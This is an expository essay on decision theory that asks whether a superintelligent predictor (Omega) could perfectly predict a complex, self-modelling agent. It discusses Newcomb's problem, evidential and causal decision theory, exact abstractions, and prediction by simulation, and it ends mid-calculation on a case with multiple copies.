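# Could a superintelligence perfectly predict a complex, self-modelling agent? The existence of Omega and what it means for decision theory

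## Omega and the question of whether it could exist

Omega is a hypothetical superintelligence that predicts what someone will choose and acts on the prediction before they choose. Writers on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, use it to build test cases where rival theories lead to different choices. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Most of the argument since then has been about what to do when facing such a predictor. Whether one could exist is a separate question, especially if the agent is complicated, knows a good deal about its own mind and can reason about the predictor in turn.

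### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined her and predicted which she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. She knows all of this except the prediction, and nothing she does now can change what the opaque box holds.

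| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original problem, according to a footnote in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), and later authors made the $1,000 visible to simplify the explanation. Nozick also had the predictor withhold the million from anyone it expected to choose at random, a rule that many versions omit.

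The argument for taking one box relies on the predictor's accuracy. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor almost certainly predicted that and filled it, so she leaves with a million. If she takes both, the predictor almost certainly predicted that and left the opaque box empty, so she leaves with only a thousand.

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already either put the million in the box or left it out. If the million is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, taking both brings $1,000 more. In a reply to readers' letters that Martin Gardner printed in his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick pointed out that two-boxers fully expect to go home with only $1,000 and still think that taking both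 is best.

Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with an answer, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave some other answer.

### Two theories of choice

Each argument rests on a general theory. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects she expects to be best. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, because acts that cause good outcomes are also evidence of them.

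EDT and CDT disagree here. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, EDT values one-boxing at R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives a worked example with R at 0.9, where the values are $900,000 and $101,000. EDT favours one-boxing for any R above 0.5005. CDT instead uses the agent's probability p that the box is full. Her act can't affect the contents, so p is the same for both choices. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of R.

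Nozick gave an example of why someone might refuse to treat evidence as a reason for acting. A man knows that his father was one of two people, one of whom carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would enjoy graduate school a little more than professional baseball. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because choosing graduate school would be a sign that he has the gene, since nothing he chooses now can alter who his father was. A one-boxer who agrees must explain how Newcomb's problem is different. One possible difference is that the predictor studies how the agent decides, whereas the gene only gives the man a tendency, so it is worth knowing how the predictor works.

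### From Nozick's being to Omega

Nozick left the predictor's nature open. He suggested it might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains to check a theory of human psychology. The name "Omega", which stuck in online discussion, comes from the blogs of the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) is a much-quoted source for the name, though it may not be the first. It describes a superintelligence from another galaxy, "whom we shall call Omega", which sets out its boxes and flies away, having been right on each of 100 observed occasions. Aaronson's *Dude, it's like you read my mind* tells the same story about a superintelligent "Predictor" that has played hundreds of times and never been wrong.

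Omega has since acquired a standard set of properties. According to a half-joking list on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, Omega has no known errors in hundreds of experiments, does not travel in time, does not control minds, and relies on "ordinary computational inference". The exclusions matter because if Omega could see the future, the agent's choice would in effect cause the prediction, and no puzzle would remain. If it could control her mind, it would be causing her choice instead of predicting it. Neal sets much the same conditions: the predictor is part of the physical world, cannot see the future, and alters how people think at most in mundane ways when it examines them.

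No one has settled how accurate Omega is supposed to be. According to an old LessWrong wiki entry, its predictions "almost certainly" come true. The later entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site devoted to AI alignment, allows for either a perfect or an almost perfect Omega.

Both entries liken Omega to Laplace's demon. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all of that data. For that intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Omega's job is much smaller, since it has to predict only one choice by one person, not the path of every atom. But the job is harder in another way because Omega, unlike Laplace's intelligence, is part of the universe it predicts, acts on its forecast, and deals with an agent who knows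 that there is a forecast.

Nozick noted that determinism does not entail predictability, even in principle, because the laws that fix events might not be computable. He also noted that predictability does not entail determinism, since a being might see the future directly, though Omega is supposed to predict without that ability.

### What exactly is Omega supposed to be able to do?

"Omega predicts your choice" can mean several things, and an argument that defeats one of them may leave the others alone.

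*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* stipulates that Omega has been right 100 times out of 100, and *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* stipulates thousands of games without a mistake. These records cover only past games. High reliability is a stronger claim because it also covers the next game, and infallibility is stronger still. A predictor that errs on average once in a hundred games would still have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through a hundred games without a mistake. The three claims are easy to confuse. In the problem statement of *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the agent knows only that thousands of past predictions were correct, but the one-box argument that follows assumes that the prediction is always correct.

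The philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes an inerrant predictor, which is in fact always right, from an infallible one, which is necessarily always right. He defends two-boxing against a merely inerrant predictor but thinks the infallible case is different. He once credited this idea to Nozick, but later accepted that Nozick had never discussed how the two kinds of predictor are related. Others deny that certainty makes a difference. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Arif Ahmed, a prominent expositor of EDT, calls a predictor infallible if it is certain to be actually correct. He argues that treating this as a special case is irrational and the product of a known cognitive illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Howard Sobel reached a similar view from the causal side, holding that even when the prediction is certain to be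 accurate, the agent would still have done better by taking both boxes. Newcomb's collaborator Gregory Benford recalls, with David Wolpert in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), that Newcomb himself did not insist on a perfect predictor. Newcomb said he would just take the one box, since there was no point in fighting a God-like being.

An accurate figure for a predictor's overall reliability can still mislead. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts "both" is right 99% of the time but has no skill, since it is wrong about every one-boxer. This is why R is conditional on the choice. R also has to hold for the agent who is deciding. Neal points out that if Omega is right about 90% of people, someone with an unusual trait may suspect that she belongs to the other 10%, and she can then infer little about her own case from its success with everyone else.

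In Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts a single act. Other problems require it to predict a policy, which is a full rule for what the agent would do given each thing she might observe. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 on arrival. The Alignment Forum's entry on perfect predictors raises a difficulty with an agent who would never pay. A perfect driver leaves her in the desert, so she never refuses to pay in town, and he has no such act to predict. The usual fix is to have the driver predict how she would respond if given the experience of being in town. *Towards a New Decision Theory* builds the same idea into a short program for another puzzle, in which Omega tosses a coin and what it does after tails depends on whether the agent would have handed over $100 after heads. The prediction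 function takes the agent's program and the observation "heads" as inputs.

A policy involves much more to predict than a single choice. With two options and ten possible observations, there are 2^10, or 1,024, policies. Most of any policy concerns situations that never occur, so no track record can directly confirm that part of the prediction.

The remaining distinction concerns the order of "every" and "some". Consider these three claims:

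- For every agent, some predictor is right about that agent.
- Some predictor is right about every agent.
- Some agent is such that every predictor is wrong about it.

Wolpert and Benford cite a proof that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task. If agents can supply such tasks, the second claim is false. The third does not follow, because each predictor may fail on some agent without there being one agent on which they all fail. The first claim is almost trivially true of a single choice between two options, as long as the choice does not depend on what the predictor does. If one program always prints "one box" and another always prints "both", one of them will be right, but nobody would call it Omega. The thought experiments need a predictor that gets the answer from knowledge of the agent, and an agent with good reason to believe that it does.

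### Complex agents and agents that model themselves

Complexity can make an agent hard to predict for different reasons. A human brain contains an enormous amount of detail, and a predictor that needed all of it would have trouble measuring it, even before reasoning about it. A choice might also come at the end of a long computation with no shortcut, so that even a predictor with every relevant fact could run out of time. Or the choice might be so finely balanced that two nearly identical brains would choose differently, and a tiny error in the data could make the prediction wrong.

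A complex agent can still be predictable, since Omega needs to predict only one bit, whether the agent takes one box or both. Someone who has spent a career defending CDT has as complicated a brain as anyone but will very probably take both boxes. Neal observes that if all the participants were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, whichever it was, and the predictor's task would be trivial.

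Self-modelling also comes in degrees, from a person who remembers which box she favoured the last time the subject came up to a program that can read its own source code. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats self-modelling as the normal condition of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent can think about itself as it thinks about other objects, and other reasoners can think about it too. An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it should know what it will do before it has decided. Real agents are not logically omniscient, but they may run into the same problem.

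The agent is hard to predict because her beliefs about the prediction help cause her choice. To predict that choice correctly, Omega must also model those beliefs correctly, and they may include beliefs about Omega itself. Her beliefs about Omega can even determine which act is best. According to *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020), two-boxing is the only optimal choice if she does not believe that Omega knows more than she does about her own decision system.

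But an agent's self-knowledge can also help the predictor. Yudkowsky argued that an AI built to two-box would rewrite itself to one-box if it anticipated that it might face Newcomb's problem, because access to its own code makes it easy to commit. Such an agent wants Omega to predict it correctly. The hard cases are agents that can model the predictor and want it to fail.

### Two questions

People have doubted the predictor since the popular discussion began. Among those first 148 letters, 13 called the problem's conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four said that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction. Maitzen and Wilson argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that the set-up generates a regress which leaves the problem ill-formed. Neal quotes Ahmed's remark that a version with only 90% accuracy "never has faced and never will face any real person".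 Neal disagrees and describes ways to stage a real version with modest accuracy. But he sets the perfect predictor aside because he does not see how the real world could contain one, or how a participant could ever be absolutely certain of having met one.

The usual answer to such doubts is that they miss the purpose of these problems. When someone asked in the LessWrong post *Is Omega Impossible?* whether problems built on an impossible being were worth anything, one commenter replied that they are idealised tests of formal decision theories, especially where agents model themselves and each other, and that nobody poses them to prepare for meeting Omega. The commenter added that some of the problems may turn out to be ill-posed, and that each has to be checked. The reply therefore leaves open whether such a predictor can exist for a complex agent that models itself, and whether decision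 theory needs it to.

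## Predicting simple agents exactly, and complex agents through abstractions

People already predict some very simple agents with near certainty. Anyone who knows what thermostats do can tell that one set to 20 degrees in a cold room will turn the boiler on, then turn it off once the room is warm. *True Believers* (1981), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions assume that the device is working properly. To predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium would do, in Dennett's example, one would have to use physics.

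### Proving what a program will do

With a short program one can often do better, because what it will do follows from its text. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare set out a method for proving such things in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare's example is a program that divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using only subtraction:

1. Set r to x, and set q to 0.
2. As long as r is at least y, subtract y from r, add 1 to q, and check again.
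3. When r is less than y, stop.

We can work out what the program will end up with from the quantity r + y × q. At the start this equals x, since r is x and q is 0. Each pass through step 2 takes y away from r and raises y × q by y, so the total still equals x at the end. The program stops only when r is less than y, so q must be the quotient and r the remainder. Whether the program stops at all needs a separate argument. If y is at least 1, it stops because r gets smaller on every pass, but if y is 0, it runs for ever.

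Now suppose x is a billion and y is 7, and a last line makes the program play Newcomb's problem by taking one box if r is even and both if r is odd. The program will carry out step 2 a total of 142,857,142 times. Someone with pencil and paper can find the remainder by long division in about a minute. It is 6, so the program will take one box. She can predict this without running the program, even in her head, and without thinking about electrons. According to Hoare, once someone has proved that the program, the compiler and the hardware are all correct, only the reliability of the electronics limits confidence in such a prediction.

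A superintelligence might be able to predict a human being the way the woman with the pencil predicts the program. Dennett discusses a similar comparison, which Nozick suggested as an objection, in which Martians find us as simple as clever engineers find thermostats. Dennett's Martians predict people by tracking every particle, as Laplace imagined. The woman predicts the program without tracking particles, and if the comparison holds, Omega could do the same with people. It would need only an exact abstraction of the agent, meaning a simplified description that leaves out physical detail but is still enough to predict the agent's choice without error.

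One weakness of the comparison is that the prediction relied on a shortcut. Long division replaces 142 million steps with about ten, and people knew how to do it long before anyone wrote the program. Some agents may have no such shortcut for a cleverer reader to find.

### When is an abstraction exact?

An abstraction treats many different states of the agent as one. It is exact if the differences it ignores never affect her choice. One can check this by looking at the states that it merges. Given the same next input, any two merged states must lead to states that the abstraction also merges, and if the agent chooses at that point, she must choose the same way in both. In symbols, let m(s) be the simplified version of state s, and let T(s, i) be the state that follows s when input i arrives. Then, whenever m(s) = m(s′),

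m(T(s, i)) = m(T(s′, i)) for every input i,

and the agent's choice in s, if she makes one there, is the same as in s′. If this holds for a single step, it holds for any number of them.

An agent considers four arguments, one after another, each favouring either one box (+) or both boxes (−). She then takes one box if more of the arguments favoured it, and both boxes otherwise. There are 16 possible histories, such as + − − +. A predictor can ignore the order and track only the running score and the number of arguments so far. If two histories of the same length have the same score, adding the same argument to both keeps their scores equal, and the final score determines her choice. The predictor can therefore replace the 16 histories with five final scores without losing accuracy. With 20 arguments, it could replace more than a million histories with 21 scores.

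If the agent instead breaks ties by following the last argument, her choice can depend on the order of the arguments, which the predictor's abstraction discards. The histories + + − − and − − + + both score zero, but she takes both boxes after the first and one box after the second. Six of the 16 histories end in a tie, and in those the score gives no indication of her choice. The predictor can repair its abstraction by also tracking the last argument, which gives eight final states instead of five. But it must first learn the tie rule, which it can't do by watching her decide only untied cases.

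A version of the same test for random processes is called lumpability. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) calls the merging of states "strong" if it is sound whatever the states' initial probabilities, and "weak" otherwise. The strong kind would suit a predictor that has to deal with anyone, in any state of mind.

Exact merging can work even on systems that look very complicated. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for it in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update together by a fixed rule. In the simplest family, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted a simplification as successful if simplifying the row and then running the simpler rule gave the same result as running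 the original rule and then simplifying. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. When its cells are grouped in threes, and a group counts as on only if all three cells are on, the groups exactly follow rule 128, under which every finite stretch of on groups shrinks from its edges until it disappears.

They found a simplification for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason.

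In the rule 146 case, the discarded detail still affects individual cells. Two rows that look the same in groups of three can develop cell-by-cell differences that spread without limit but never show up in the groups. Similarly, a small difference between two brains might change the firing of many neurons without changing the choice of boxes.

However, a simplification can easily be exact if it leaves out almost everything. Rule 110 is a universal computer, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified even this rule to rule 0, under which every cell is off after one step. They tracked only whether a certain pattern of five cells was present, and rule 110 never produces that pattern. The simplification is therefore exact, but it predicts only that the pattern will be absent.

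The same trick works on a deterministic agent. If we sort all her possible states, together with the inputs she will receive, into those that end in one-boxing and those that end in two-boxing, we get an exact abstraction with only two states. Omega cannot use it, because it would have to predict her choice before it could tell which of the two states she is in. So a deterministic agent always has an exact abstraction, but Omega needs one whose starting state it can work out from what it can observe, and which it can run in the time it has.

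### Do people have a software level?

Computers have useful exact abstractions because engineers build them that way. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software in the natural world* that when a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They call this property causal closure, which means that what happens at the higher level depends only on other things at that level. Dennett wrote in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that tiny quantum indeterminacies in a digital machine would cancel out instead of building up, unless someone had fitted a radium randomiser.

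Nobody designed the brain to work like this. Rosas and colleagues treat whether it runs something like software as a question for measurement, and they supply mathematical tools for investigating it. They also give a reason to expect some self-contained levels in living things. An organism has to control itself and its surroundings to survive, and coarse quantities are much easier to control than fine ones. For example, it is easy to warm a glass of water but almost impossible to set the momentum of one molecule in it. This argument falls well short of showing that the level at which someone weighs up two boxes is self-contained. Rosas and colleagues tried their method on standard models, including neural networks that imitate memory, but not on people making decisions.

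An abstraction must be deterministic as well as closed to allow perfect prediction. In their framework, a level is closed if knowing the finer detail would not improve predictions of it. Pure noise meets this condition because nothing improves predictions of it. If human deliberation were closed but partly random, Omega could know everything relevant about the agent and still sometimes be wrong.

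People predict each other using an abstraction, the language of beliefs and desires. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, we calculate what it will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we follow its program and assume that nothing breaks. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational player that wants to win, and predict that it will make the best move given what it knows. Each stance takes much less work than the one before but adds an assumption. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions, and an intentional-stance prediction can also fail if the machine works perfectly but its program has a weakness.

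Predicting people from their beliefs and desires takes far less computation than predicting them from their particles. Dennett imagines a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling both watch a Mrs Gardner take a phone call. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate the whole drive, including a collision that the car only just avoids. Dennett concludes that the pattern of beliefs and desires is really there, and that a Martian who tracked only particles would miss it. Such a Martian wouldn't see, for example, that when a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market.

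That claim about merging states is plausible, but Dennett does not claim that the merging is exact. He grants that the intentional stance works "not perfectly", since people forget, tire and reason badly. It also works better for loose descriptions than for precise ones. We can't use it to predict a trader's exact purchases, but it may let us be very confident that the trader will not buy utility stocks today.

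Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) shows that such errors can arise even without the messiness of brains, using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the grid perfectly. But the grid also contains larger objects, such as gliders that crawl across it and eaters that destroy them. Rules about these objects need qualifiers such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches", because stray debris can wreck them. In principle, one could build a chess computer out of such objects. One could then predict its move by guessing which move is best, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The guess might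 be wrong, even though nothing in the grid is random or hidden.

How much this matters depends on how accurate Omega has to be. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the same noisy pattern. Jones uses a simple description, expects many errors and allows for them in the odds. Brown uses a more complicated description that makes fewer errors but takes more work for each bet. Both can get rich. An Omega that is right 90% or 99% of the time can work like Jones or Brown. A perfect Omega has no room for error, so it needs a description that leaves no noise unexplained, and a description in terms of beliefs and desires does not seem to do that.

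Perhaps Omega could use a finer description that no human psychologist has thought of, but it must be able to represent that description and fit it to the agent. Benthall, in *more on predicting agents*, illustrates the first requirement with an agent that acts on a polynomial of degree k and a predictor whose models are polynomials of degree at most j. The predictor can in principle be perfect if j is greater than k, but if j is less than k, it will usually be wrong somewhere, however much data it has.

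Having only two options to predict does not avoid this problem. Suppose the agent takes one box when (x − 1)(x − 3) is positive and both boxes when it is negative, where x is some feature of her situation. She takes one box if x is below 1 or above 3, and both boxes in between. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so a predictor limited to straight lines must get at least one of those three regions wrong. If Omega only ever meets her at x = 2, a constant prediction would be enough, but Omega would still have to know which one to make.

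A predictor also needs data to fit the description. If it knows only that the curve has degree at most j, it needs j + 1 exact observations to determine the curve. Someone who plays Newcomb's problem once may never have faced a similar choice, in which case Omega would have to learn about her by examining how she works. Benthall adds that speed is a separate limit, since a predictor might be able to represent the right function but compute it too slowly.

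Neal doubts that general patterns are enough to predict a person, because a detailed record of her will differ so much from everyone else's that even sophisticated statistics could not make good use of it. Very accurate prediction would then require a detailed simulation of her thoughts. This is a strong objection to predicting her from data about other people, but a weaker one to using an abstraction that Omega derives from her own brain. Still, if that abstraction goes through her considerations one by one, in the order they will occur to her, it is hard to say how it differs from the simulation Neal has in mind.

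### Predicting the winner but not the moves

An observer can often predict how a chess game will end without being able to predict a single move. When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky turned this difficulty into a principle. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance. They could still be confident that it would try to win, and increasingly confident that it would succeed.

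Yudkowsky had raised the same puzzle about Kasparov in *Belief in Intelligence*. He asked what a weak player believes when she believes that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, since she would guess the same next move for both. His answer is that she expects Kasparov to win.

Arbital's related entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, makes this more precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, the human opponent writes down how likely she thinks each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and thinks she has a much better chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one whose point she missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

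Vinge's Principle limits weaker minds that try to predict stronger ones, so it does not rule out Omega. But it does distinguish predicting the outcome of an agent's actions from predicting the actions themselves, which is harder. We can be confident that a strong chess player will win without knowing which moves they will make, because many different sequences of moves lead to a win. In Newcomb's problem, Omega must predict which boxes the agent will take. It cannot forecast her winnings first and infer her choice from them, because her winnings depend partly on Omega's own prediction.

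Knowing that she is clever and wants the money does not help much either. Dennett warned that intentional predictions are poor when an agent's goals and information do not dictate a single best move, and philosophers disagree about the best move in Newcomb's problem. To predict a rational agent's choice there, Omega has to know which theory of rationality she will act on.

### Is one bit easy to predict?

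A predictor can sometimes easily foresee an agent's choice without being able to predict everything else the agent does. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares imagines Omega's little sister Omicron, who can't work out what someone would draw if asked for a picture but can easily work out whether they will one-box. The drawing depends on their mood, their memories and the wind on their face, while the choice of boxes depends on a much smaller part of them, which Soares calls their decision algorithm. Someone who settled the matter years ago needs only to recognise the problem and apply their answer. A commenter on Benthall's post similarly argues that education makes people easier to predict, since a child asked for 2 + 2 might answer "green", while an adult has learned the right answer. Another commenter replied that this makes people predictable only within narrow domains.

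Newcomb's problem is a narrow domain only for some people. Soares concedes that a wavering person's choice depends on far more about him, including details of his personality and whichever arguments he has just heard. An abstraction that predicts a settled one-boxer exactly may be useless for predicting someone who is wavering, even though both give the same kind of answer.

An agent can also make its one-bit choice depend on a long computation. For example, a machine could run rule 30 for a million steps from a single "on" cell, and take one box if the middle cell is then on. Rule 30 is one of the 16 automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify. The machine is deterministic, and Omega can read its whole program, which is only a few lines long. But even though there are only two possible answers, Omega would have to run the million steps too unless it had a shortcut.

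## Prediction by running a copy of the agent

When an agent's choice results from a long computation with no shortcut, Omega can still predict it by running the same computation first. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". To predict whether Lewis would take the extra thousand dollars, someone could build a replica of him, present it with the same two boxes and watch what it did.

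Lewis thought the replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate of him, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a pattern of beads on an abacus, as long as it corresponded to him in the respects that matter to the choice. Even a poor replica would have some predictive value. The easiest one to find is another person in the same position, which is how Lewis connected Newcomb's problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that problem, two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Each prisoner's choice serves as a rough prediction of the other's. As in Newcomb's problem, the prediction has to be right only slightly more than half the time for EDT and CDT to disagree.

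### How it would work

Neal describes how a predictor could do this with a human being:

1. While the agent waits in an examination room, Omega measures her brain and body in great detail.
2. It also records everything in the room where she will make up her mind. That room must be sealed off from the outside world.
3. It runs a simulation of her deliberating in that room, faster than real time.
4. It notes whether the simulated agent takes one box or both.
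5. It fills the real opaque box or leaves it empty, and only then lets her into the room.

Omega has to copy the room as well as the agent, because her surroundings affect her thoughts. In one of Neal's examples, her choice might depend on whether her pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Omega doesn't need to decide beforehand what the simulated opaque box contains, because the box stays shut until the copy has chosen. If no computer could run the simulation faster than she thinks, Omega could slow her down by putting her in a strong gravitational field on her way to the room. Neal notes that known physics allows this but that it is utterly impractical.

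Measuring the agent is a more serious obstacle. Classical physics would let Omega measure her as precisely as it liked without disturbing her, but the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. A good enough copy might still be possible if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that Omega could in principle make a conscious being very like the agent, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently. If so, simulation would make Omega at best a nearly perfect predictor of human agents.

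### Does very accurate prediction require a copy?

Aaronson argues that it does, because predicting this one choice is "you-complete". The term comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if solving it would be enough to solve all the others. On this view, anyone who can reliably predict whether you will take one box can predict everything else about you, because you could make the choice depend on anything. Aaronson imagines a man whose thoughts wander from the pompous predictor to a summer camp counsellor who once scolded him for hiding candy bars. The man counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict that, Omega would have to know which memories would come to mind, the counsellor's name, and that the man would start counting letters.

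One reader objected that Omega might need to predict only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any feeling or childhood memory. Another reader pointed out that people have limited computing power and can't base a choice on just anything. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that the predictor must be able to foresee the choice and anything else about you or your surroundings that the choice might depend on.

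The narrower claim is much easier to accept, but it no longer shows that Omega must run a full copy of every agent to predict it. Omega has to know a great deal about the man who counts letters, but much less about a settled one-boxer.

Aaronson's further step, from a predictor to a copy, is partly a matter of definition, since he defines a complete emulation of a person as anything that can predict her behaviour. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) justifies this definition on the grounds that if two entities respond to every situation exactly as you would, it is hard to justify calling one of them you and the other a mere model. That may be so, but Omega has to be right about only one situation, and a system that correctly predicts her binary choice there need not respond as she would to anything else.

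Neal's argument for simulation depends instead on how accurate the predictor has to be. If the target is, say, 0.9999, anything less than a detailed simulation would fail with people whose thoughts vary a lot, such as someone whose choice depends on whether a particular memory happens to surface. If Omega could predict everyone else perfectly by simpler means but could only guess about these people, it would be wrong about half of them. It could then meet the target only if they made up no more than one in 5,000 of the people it predicts.

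Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, had already argued that anyone who wants us to take the paradox seriously should at least hint at how such accurate predictions could be made without simulation or backward causation.

An exact abstraction that is not itself a mind would meet that demand. If a person's deliberation had a shortcut, as the division program does, Omega could work out her choice without creating anything that thinks her thoughts.

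For someone who is wavering, though, an abstraction that followed each of her doubts might well count as a mind by the same standard as a full simulation. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky worried about this as a practical problem, because an AI that looks for the most accurate model of the people around it may end up with one so detailed that it is itself a person.

The Alignment Forum's entry on the *nonperson predicate* describes a test that labels a computation either "Definitely not a person" or "Don't know", and never gives the first label to a person. Omega could use such a test to restrict itself to models labelled "Definitely not a person". But according to the entry, a search for accurate models of people would tend to find flaws in the test, and it is unknown whether any model that passed could predict a wavering person with an accuracy of 0.9999. Neal's argument is therefore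 a good reason to expect simulation, given that nobody has described another method, but it doesn't prove that no other method exists.

### The agent might be the copy

If the copy is conscious and has the same thoughts as the agent, then someone deliberating in front of the boxes can't tell whether she is the real agent or the copy. Aaronson points out that pinching herself won't help, because the copy pinches itself too and feels the same thing. If she is the copy, her choice will cause Omega to fill the box or leave it empty, but if she is the real agent, Omega has already done one or the other.

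The table gives the real agent's winnings in each case.

| | She is real; the copy took one box | She is real; the copy took both | She is the copy; the real agent will take one box | She is the copy; the real agent will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

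Taking both boxes is no longer better in every case. Neal assumes that she gives equal probability to being real and being the copy, and that she wants the real agent to get the money either way. According to CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is then

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the same CDT figure of $499,500 in favour of one box. It does not depend on the accuracy R, because the agent may be the original or the copy, and in either role the causal effect of her choice is the same whatever the other one does. EDT also favours one box, by R × $999,000. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure, because EDT also counts her choice as evidence that the other one has probably chosen the same way. If both of them take one box instead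 of two, the total gain is 2 × $499,500, or $999,000.

The calculation also affects an old argument for two-boxing. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes and would obviously advise taking both. Neal replied in 2006 that if the chooser is in the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will tell her to take only one.

Lewis described the replica but never considered that he might be it. He would take the thousand however reliable the process was, because he thought nothing he did could affect whether he got the million. That premise is false if he is the copy, since the copy's choice determines the prediction. Neal finds it strange that simulation has come up several times in the literature on Newcomb's problem without anyone noticing this consequence.

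One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent is supposed to know that she is choosing after Omega has filled the box. Neal accepts that someone might read the rules this strictly, but holds that Newcomb's problem with a very accurate predictor would then be impossible. In his view, EDT loses some support on either reading. Its defenders appeal to the common intuition that taking one box must be right when the predictor is almost never wrong. But if a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the agent, CDT would also favour taking one box.

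### What if Omega runs several copies?

An Omega whose simulations were slightly unreliable might run several and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three copies, where each of them, and the real agent, takes one box with the same probability p and their random choices are independent. The opaque box is full if at least two copies take one box, which has probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

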